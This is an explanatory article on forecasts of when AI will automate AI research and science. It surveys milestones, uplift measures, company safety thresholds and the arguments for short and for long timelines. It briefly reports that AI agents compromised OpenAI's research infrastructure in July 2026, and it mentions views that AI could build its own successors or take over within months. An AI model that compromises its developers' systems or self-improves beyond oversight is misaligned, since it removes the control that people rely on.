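# When AI will automate scientific research: forecasts and the evidence for them

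## What automating research means, and what a forecast of it must specify

Research automation is the use of artificial intelligence to do research work that people used to do. It has already begun at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Researchers there hand much of their coding, and some of their experiments, to AI *agents*, which are AI models that work through many steps towards a goal using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It is still unclear when such systems will do the rest of a scientist's job, including choosing what to study. Published dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for quite different events.

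Most forecasts start with AI R&D, the research and development of better AI systems, mainly because those systems can then do AI research better. Automating another field, such as chemistry, doesn't directly improve the AI doing the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, traces the idea of this feedback loop to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. It is now called *recursive self-improvement*, and it means that AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI use inside the company that makes the Claude models, no system does this yet, and it is not inevitable that one will.

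There are also practical reasons. AI R&D happens mostly on computers, which suits present systems, and the people doing it know their own models' weaknesses and can choose tasks accordingly.

### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, a team might suspect that its model would get better at mathematics if it trained on more worked proofs. Somebody decides whether the idea deserves staff and *compute* (chips and time on them) when dozens of other ideas need the same chips. Somebody designs the test, including what would count as an improvement. The team builds the dataset and the code, runs the training on a cluster while watching for crashes, and analyses whether any gain is real or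 an accident of the test. It then communicates the result to whoever chooses what goes into the next large model.

Epoch AI splits these phases into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). The intermediate levels help in interpreting almost any claim about automation. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgement. It also notes that future AI might improve AI in ways unlike anything human researchers do, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

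Another common but cruder split is between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, choose among them and interpret surprises, while engineers write the code, fix the bugs and keep the experiments running. AI has taken on more of the engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal data on how the company's researchers used coding agents, sorted by Epoch AI's phases. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

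Researchers don't agree on what AI R&D includes. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of ideas, experiments and analysis that includes safety research. A forecaster who includes chip factories will probably name a later date than one who includes only software, and both could be right.

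### The milestones

Five milestones come up again and again, here in the order in which people usually expect them.

1. A *research intern*, in OpenAI's usage, is a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached this point in September 2026.
2. The *automated coder* is a milestone of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.
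3. An *automated AI researcher* is OpenAI's next goal: a system that advances deep learning (the method behind current AI models) and alignment (the work of making AI follow human intentions), still under human supervision.
4. *Full automation of AI R&D* is the point at which AI does essentially all AI research and development and human labour adds almost nothing. If every human researcher went on leave, progress would hardly slow.
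5. *AI that matches human scientists in every field* extends the claim to laboratories, clinics and fieldwork, where an experiment may need a reagent or a patient.

These milestones are usually listed in this order, but they could be reached in a different one. An intern works on many phases of research but needs direction in all of them, while an automated coder is very good at writing code but may be poor at deciding what to work on. The automated-coder test is also easier to pass than it seems. A company could pass it while its engineers still caught mistakes that the AI missed, as long as losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers.

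Someone who says that AI will automate AI research by 2028 and someone who says 2032 may expect the same events but define automation differently. March 2028 is OpenAI's target for an automated researcher that people supervise. The later date comes from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Both dates would be right if OpenAI met its target and people went on choosing projects and approving results for another four years, before their share of the work fell to one per cent. A third person could expect the same events but answer 2045 because they count drug trials as research.

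AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that divide AI R&D into many tasks. Both estimate how much more "effective compute" (raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) it takes to get from 20% of the tasks automated to all of them. Two people using such a model with the same assumptions could therefore give dates years apart if one defines automating research as automating 20% of the tasks and the other as automating all of them.

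### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Evidence about progress towards these milestones measures four different things: capability on tests, the share of tasks that AI does, uplift and acceleration. Arguments often become confused because people quote a measure of one as though it were a measure of another.

Capability on tests is the easiest to obtain. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In CORE-Bench, for example, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later the benchmark had reached *saturation*, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them. Chan and colleagues doubt that such scores convert directly into productivity, because real workplaces add friction and most benchmarks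 cover software engineering but not generating and ranking ideas.

The share of tasks done by AI measures the work AI actually does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Writing code is one activity in the build phase, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the whole job AI does.

*Uplift* is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Estimates of uplift depend on how output is measured. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 people on its research teams in March, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

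*Acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities advance because AI helps with the research. It can stay near zero while the other three rise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although some components of that work were becoming automated.

The share of research work that AI automates can differ widely from the resulting gains in effective labour and in the speed of progress. METR's model contains the expression L/(1 − f), where L is human labour and f is the share of the work that AI has taken over, with people concentrating on whatever remains. At f = 0.5 a team works as if it were twice its size, at 0.9 ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies effective labour tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. This generously assumes that the AI's part never becomes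 the slow part and that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. METR also applies diminishing returns to labour and includes compute as another input, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour may speed up progress by far less than a hundredfold.

### What a forecast states

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each year in which the event might happen and usually some chance to it never happening. The AI Futures Project publishes its team's expectations for the full automation of software engineering in this form. Newspapers generally report the *median*, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

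A median doesn't show the spread or shape of a forecast. Someone whose median is 2032 might put a 10% chance on 2028 or earlier and a 10% chance on 2055 or later. These distributions tend to have a long tail on the late side, because a project can overrun by decades but can't finish before it starts. The most likely year then falls before the median, so comparing one forecaster's most likely year with another's median would make even identical forecasts appear to disagree.

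Forecasts also depend on conditions that are often unstated, usually that investment and the supply of chips keep growing and that nobody pauses development. These conditions can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. A two-week stop hardly changes a forecast, but a government could order a longer one. A forecast that assumes no pause and one that allows for a pause can have medians years apart, even if they share all their technical assumptions.

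Modellers can show which assumptions most affect their forecasts. When METR varied its model's parameters one at a time, it found that a slower pace of automation and steeper diminishing returns to software improvement delayed 99% automation the most.

A forecast should also specify the cost of the system and where the event happens. Cost matters because a system that could replace a researcher at a hundred times the salary would change little. Location matters because progress may be hidden. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI R&D speeds up enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. In that scenario, outsiders couldn't check a forecast of the first occurrence anywhere until well after the event. Company targets, such as OpenAI's target of March 2028, are statements of intent. Without a probability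 attached, readers can't tell from them how likely the company thinks success is.

### The thresholds that make the date matter

Three leading developers include the automation of AI R&D in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once its models reach stated capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

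In February 2026, the best-known wording of Anthropic's threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of improvement in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) revised the text to clarify that it meant the rate of improvement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is that the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect aggregate capabilities to progress twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended run it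 saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

A footnote in the policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold scaleup. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would not be enough, since algorithmic efficiency would then grow ninefold and the total scaleup would be 27-fold.

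Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Two of them concern machine-learning R&D. A model reaches *acceleration level 1* when its use in AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates"; the framework does not quantify "substantially". It reaches *automation level 1* when it could do all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. For automation level 1, the company recommends stricter protection against theft of the model, because a thief with enough compute could quickly use it to develop much more powerful systems. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), safety reviews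 for advanced capabilities of this kind also cover large deployments inside the company, where a model that does AI research would be used.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model that reaches it needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. One indicator is new model generations arriving five times as fast for several months. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this indicator comes too late, since about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. That estimate is fair, since seven months at five times the old pace is 35 months of progress. How much the delay matters depends on whether OpenAI would act on earlier signs. The post also complains that nobody has defined a "generational improvement" precisely enough to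 measure. That objection is harder to answer, and Google DeepMind's use of "substantially" is open to it too.

The thresholds also fall at different points along the milestones. Anthropic's substitution test and Google DeepMind's automation level are close to full automation of AI R&D. The acceleration tests don't correspond to any milestone, because a company might double its rate of progress while people still choose every project, and a company short of compute might replace all its researchers with AI and progress barely faster.

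## The case for automation within a few years

Some of the people closest to AI research expect AI to take over most or all of it by the end of 2028. They argue that AI already does much of the work, that most of the rest is the same kind of work, and that AI is improving at the skills where it still falls short the way it improved at earlier ones. They include staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to build such systems, and independent forecasters who want those companies to pause.

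### What they forecast

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave the date as March 2028, according to The Information. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that he describes the goal as "a whole research lab in a data center". According to Fortune (2026), the system, unlike the intern, would set its own research questions. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

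In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave "a likely chance (60%+)" to "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. That would require more autonomy than OpenAI's supervised researcher. He explained the phrase as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The forecast is about what a system could do, so it could come true even at a company that still kept people in charge. He expected a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably a small model first, because the most advanced ones cost so much more.

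A month later, Clark and Marina Favaro published the Anthropic Institute's essay on AI that builds itself. The essay doesn't predict a date, but it describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results, and they say the evidence supports this outcome. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they call plausible.

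The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must do more than the automated coder. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), it must do all the coding for a leading AI project and also match a top human team at choosing research directions, designing experiments and interpreting results.

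The project's methods give dates more than a year apart. Its main model, restricted to runs that match recent evidence, has a median of February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The authors also put a 35–65% chance on AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report, published five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

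Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares the general view but is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down.

### AI already does most of the coding

AI systems are software, so a large part of making them is writing and fixing code. Clark points to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, on which the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. He says most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI and increasingly use it to write tests and check code too. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but he is unsure how much of AI research it can do.

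This premise would be wrong in practice if people spent so long specifying, reviewing and repairing the AI's code that they saved little time. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew, and at OpenAI people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Producing more code, even good code, doesn't increase research output proportionally. METR (2026) estimated the effect with a standard economic formula, Cobb–Douglas. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI multiplies the code they produce by M but helps with nothing else, their research output rises by a factor of M^β. With half their time spent on coding and eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project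 needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, researchers who coded eight times as fast would finish only about 1.8 times as many projects.

### The tasks keep getting longer and harder

To delegate a task, a researcher has to trust the AI's skill and its ability to work for a while without correction. Clark thinks both have improved steadily. He cites METR's estimates that AI in 2022 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and that AI in early 2026 did so at tasks that take about 12 hours. Many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take only a few hours, so they are already within that range. Anthropic's essay projects that the range could include tasks of several weeks in 2027.

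The growth could level off. Favaro and Clark concede that their exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, although they had seen no bend by June. The growth could also continue on tests without carrying over to research, if a month-long project differs from a day-long task in more than length. Three weeks into a project, a researcher may have to recognize that they started with the wrong question, and a test made of well-specified tasks might never require that.

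### Most research is incremental

Clark argues that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the compute, fix what breaks, and scale up again. They also run many variations of existing experiments. He names two exceptions: the transformer, which is the design behind today's leading language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input. Anthropic makes the same argument in its essay, writing that ideas like these "arrive years apart" and that progress in between depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly.

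If that is right, AI could automate its own development without being very original. Clark thought in May that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, and he accepted that progress without them would be slower.

The argument depends heavily on this premise, which is easy to overstate. Researchers may spend most of their time on incremental work while most of the gains come from a few ideas. If so, automating the incremental work would speed up the less important part of research. The argument would also fail if current methods stopped producing gains before AI could find replacements. Favaro and Clark allow for this in their stall scenario, where further progress needs a new architecture.

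AI also doesn't do all incremental work equally well. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In PostTrainBench, another test that Clark cites, an agent tries to improve a small model's benchmark scores through further training. The best agents scored 25–28% in April, against 51% for the versions trained by expert teams at AI companies. That is a demanding comparison, but this kind of training is a routine part of AI development.

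### The missing skills are improving too

The main skill AI systems still lack is *research taste*, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark suggest that it "might be just another AI capability", one that systems fail at for a time and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes and solve riddles.

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using its own researchers' work. Staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. The sample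 favours the AI, since the human choice had room for improvement in every case. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the models' judgement is improving than that it matches a researcher's.

More recently, in August, the AI Futures Project reported a preliminary finding by P-Zero Research, a testing group, that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

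The need for verifiable answers may be the weak point. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a model can practise on huge numbers of programs. But it may take six months to learn whether a research direction was worth the time, and even then people may disagree. If research taste depends on feedback that slow, it may not improve the way coding did. Favaro and Clark admit that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it.

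The AI Futures Project's dates are especially sensitive to how fast AI's research taste improves. Its straight-line extrapolation reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even without a runaway feedback loop speeding up progress, but only if taste keeps improving at the recent rate until it matches that of the best human teams.

### Each gain speeds up the next

A better AI model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and that model helps them even more. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI now makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Investors are also funding the automation of AI research directly. Clark notes that one startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million for this purpose.

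Even if the loop is real, it could weaken. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, faster research may only keep progress steady. Compute could also run short. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, and expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Growth in the compute available for experiments may also have contributed to the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now calls this growth a likely driver in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. If so, some of the speedup that Lifland and colleagues credit to AI came from more compute.

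### If people keep choosing the direction

Favaro and Clark also offer a weaker version of the argument, which they call a conservative reading of their evidence. If Claude never acquires good research taste, people would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and AI would do the rest. Each researcher would direct far more work than before, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. OpenAI's supervised researcher would also fit this scenario.

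The weaker version is easier to defend because it doesn't need AI to learn taste, but it fails if directing and checking the work takes much more than a few per cent of the effort. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this danger. They cite Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace, and say that Anthropic's staff already have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

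They also say that this version implies "compounding acceleration", which is harder to establish. Under METR's expression for effective labour, L/(1 − f), a team that hands 95% of its work to AI has the labour of a team twenty times its size. If the share stays at 95%, the multiplier stays at twenty, so research would run faster than before, but this gain wouldn't make it keep accelerating. For progress to compound, better models would have to take over part of the remaining 5% or get more out of each hour of human direction.

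### Disagreements and interests

Some of the differences in date reflect intuition. One AI Futures Project author expected the automated coder later than his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo did, and guessed that the biggest reason was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents would lead.

They differ more sharply over what to do. OpenAI is still working towards its target but says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

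OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems whose progress they forecast, and the prospect of automated research can attract investors, customers and staff. This is a good reason to give little weight to a target stated without evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt benchmark scores that outsiders can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the companies' leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little.

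Companies can also have a reason to understate how much their progress has sped up. Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration of its research. 凤凰网 reports that METR reviewed the company's August risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models, but its November dates rest largely on Anthropic's data. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal records and interviewing staff, under an agreement that let Anthropic remove confidential material from the published report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging the main conclusions. A published curve supports the near-doubling in the rate of benchmark gains. Much less public evidence supports the claim that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR on that point.

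## The case for a decade or more

Someone could accept all of Anthropic's figures and still expect that automating research will take another decade or more. Forecasters who hold this view point out that AI has improved most at work that is easy to specify and check. They expect the rest of a researcher's job to take much longer to automate, and they doubt that speeding up some parts of research will speed up the whole by much.

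### Late capability and late effects

Some people give late dates because they doubt that AI will soon be able to do the work. Others think it may be able to soon, but that the world will take decades to make full use of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call people who expect slow effects "economic skeptics" and distinguish them from critics of current methods, such as Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

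The best-known economic sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and they count electricity as a normal technology.

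Narayanan returned to that comparison in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first tried putting electric power where the steam engine had been, and it didn't work. They took 40 years to learn to send power wherever they wanted it and to rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks the equivalent reorganisation for AI has barely started, even in software engineering.

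This is a good argument for late effects across the economy, but it has little bearing on when AI will automate AI research. AI companies build the tools themselves and can reorganise their teams without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement is "achievable in the lab", and says his framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern.

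He also thinks AI is still a long way from replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. A company might announce recursive self-improvement when its AI had only proposed thousands of small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine tuning of a model's settings. Replacing human creativity would be much harder.

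### Erdil's estimates

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, meaning all the jobs that people can do from home. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at about 30%. He first estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from such jobs, then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

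If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 the company had been adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take 250 years. Erdil thought the most likely path lay in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He noted that internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold.

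Revenue measures what customers buy, but an AI company could automate its own research without selling the result. Erdil's forecast therefore applies to AI research only if a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, which he thinks it is. In his view, people who disagree picture research as coding and reasoning and forget how messy a real workplace is.

He also made an estimate from computing power, assuming that AI would at first need at least as much as the brains of the people it replaced. He put a brain at 10^15 operations per second, which would make all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equal to about four million brains. He calculated that the total could reach ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years if chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them.

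Four million brains are far too few to replace everyone who works from home, but more than enough to replace a few hundred thousand AI researchers. The estimate therefore gives little reason to expect the automation of AI research to come later, unless the chips needed for experiments run short.

Erdil expected large economic effects later still. His median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

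### The last tasks

A job consists of many tasks, and a company that automates most of them still needs somebody to do the rest. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering something that people can rely on and answer for. He thinks AI is shrinking only the execution, which was originally perhaps a third of the work. If that third disappeared, engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. Sarma and colleagues used language models for most of the drafting of their own report, but directed, checked and revised the work themselves.

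Narayanan's figure is hard to reconcile with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported. Even if the true uplift was only threefold, AI must have removed at least two-thirds of the work needed for each unit of output. Either execution is a much larger share of research at Anthropic than of ordinary software engineering, or AI is already helping with the other parts.

Narayanan also cites radiology and translation. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. AI came close to human standards in translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly the same. These examples are better evidence that AI's effects will come late than that its capabilities will. Employment can hold up while AI does more of each job, because people buy more of the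 work when it gets cheaper.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but without people it would all stand idle. This record of people remaining necessary is impressive, but it comes from machines that could each do only a few things. It also doesn't show how long the last stage of automation would take, since a sector could need people for 1% of its tasks one year and for none of them the next.

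Erdil's theory of why the last tasks should be hard rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. In his theory, AI has its largest advantage in tasks for which evolution didn't prepare the brain. He estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that agents were starting to do. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI reached the remaining tasks.

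His own forecasts now suggest that AI will soon be able to do some of those tasks. In November 2026 he predicted that within a year AI would be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What is easy to score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

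An agent can score well and still be unreliable, even on tasks with clear answers. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. Only the first agent could safely do part of a job unsupervised, but the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined didn't distinguish the two. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognize one's own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

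The sceptics' most direct evidence about research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models.

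Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the study. They also say it is not yet known whether AI needs to do open-ended research to improve itself.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks it mostly doesn't. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he argues that AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Advances on one measure often help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

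Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the difficulty is in finding measures that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Patel replied partly by citing a study he had funded on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In that study, better data explained more of the progress between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. This suggests that AI could improve its own training data without being an expert in every subject. It doesn't fully answer Wu, because somebody still has to choose how to measure whether one filter is better than another.

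A forecaster can be impressed by AI's progress on checkable tasks and still doubt that full automation is close. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the tasks don't need many new ideas. But it puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

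### Can AI be original?

The sceptics' claims about originality have weakened the most. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great Eureka moments of science, in which someone sees a surprising connection between unrelated fields or problems. He made a few exceptions for narrow areas of mathematics.

In November, Patel remarked in passing that GPT-6 solves Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Few experts had expected this so soon. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving at least one of them by 2040.

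The results in mathematics suggest that AI can produce creative work, at least where a computer can check the final answer, although Narayanan had called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". They are weaker evidence about research where nobody has posed the question yet, or where experts disagree about what counts as an answer. Patel also points out that the AI that solves these problems still can't do his video editor's job.

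### Slow experiments and other people

Many researchers depend on unwritten knowledge and on experiments that can't be hurried. Narayanan's main example is medicine, where trials of a new treatment often involve thousands of people and last 10–15 years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether simulations or different regulations could shorten such delays, which they don't regard as permanent.

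Experiments in AI research can be expensive. Erdil thinks most important advances in AI software work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them with small, cheap tests. AI as Normal Technology adds that solving one problem may reveal another. For example, the industry didn't foresee how much it would need better training environments for its models, or more energy for its data centres.

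By Amdahl's law, slow steps like these limit how much research as a whole can speed up. The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.7, far less than the growth in its code. Even that speedup would matter to a long forecast, because ten years of progress at the old pace would take about six.

### Failed predictions

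Sceptics often cite confident predictions about AI that didn't come true, such as Hinton's, but people have also underestimated what AI would be able to do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed in 2013 that computers could take over a task only if programmers planned for every contingency, which generative AI has since disproved.

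Long forecasts also have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency among forecasters to place human-level AI 15–25 years in the future, regardless of when they make the forecast, although the data are limited. Erdil's forecast of 20 years was in the middle of that range.

### Who has changed their mind

Erdil has shortened his forecast, though the definitions of automation vary. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion, his median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Daniel Kokotajlo. By April 2025, Erdil expected the automation of all remote work in about 20 years. He now works at Google DeepMind, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040.

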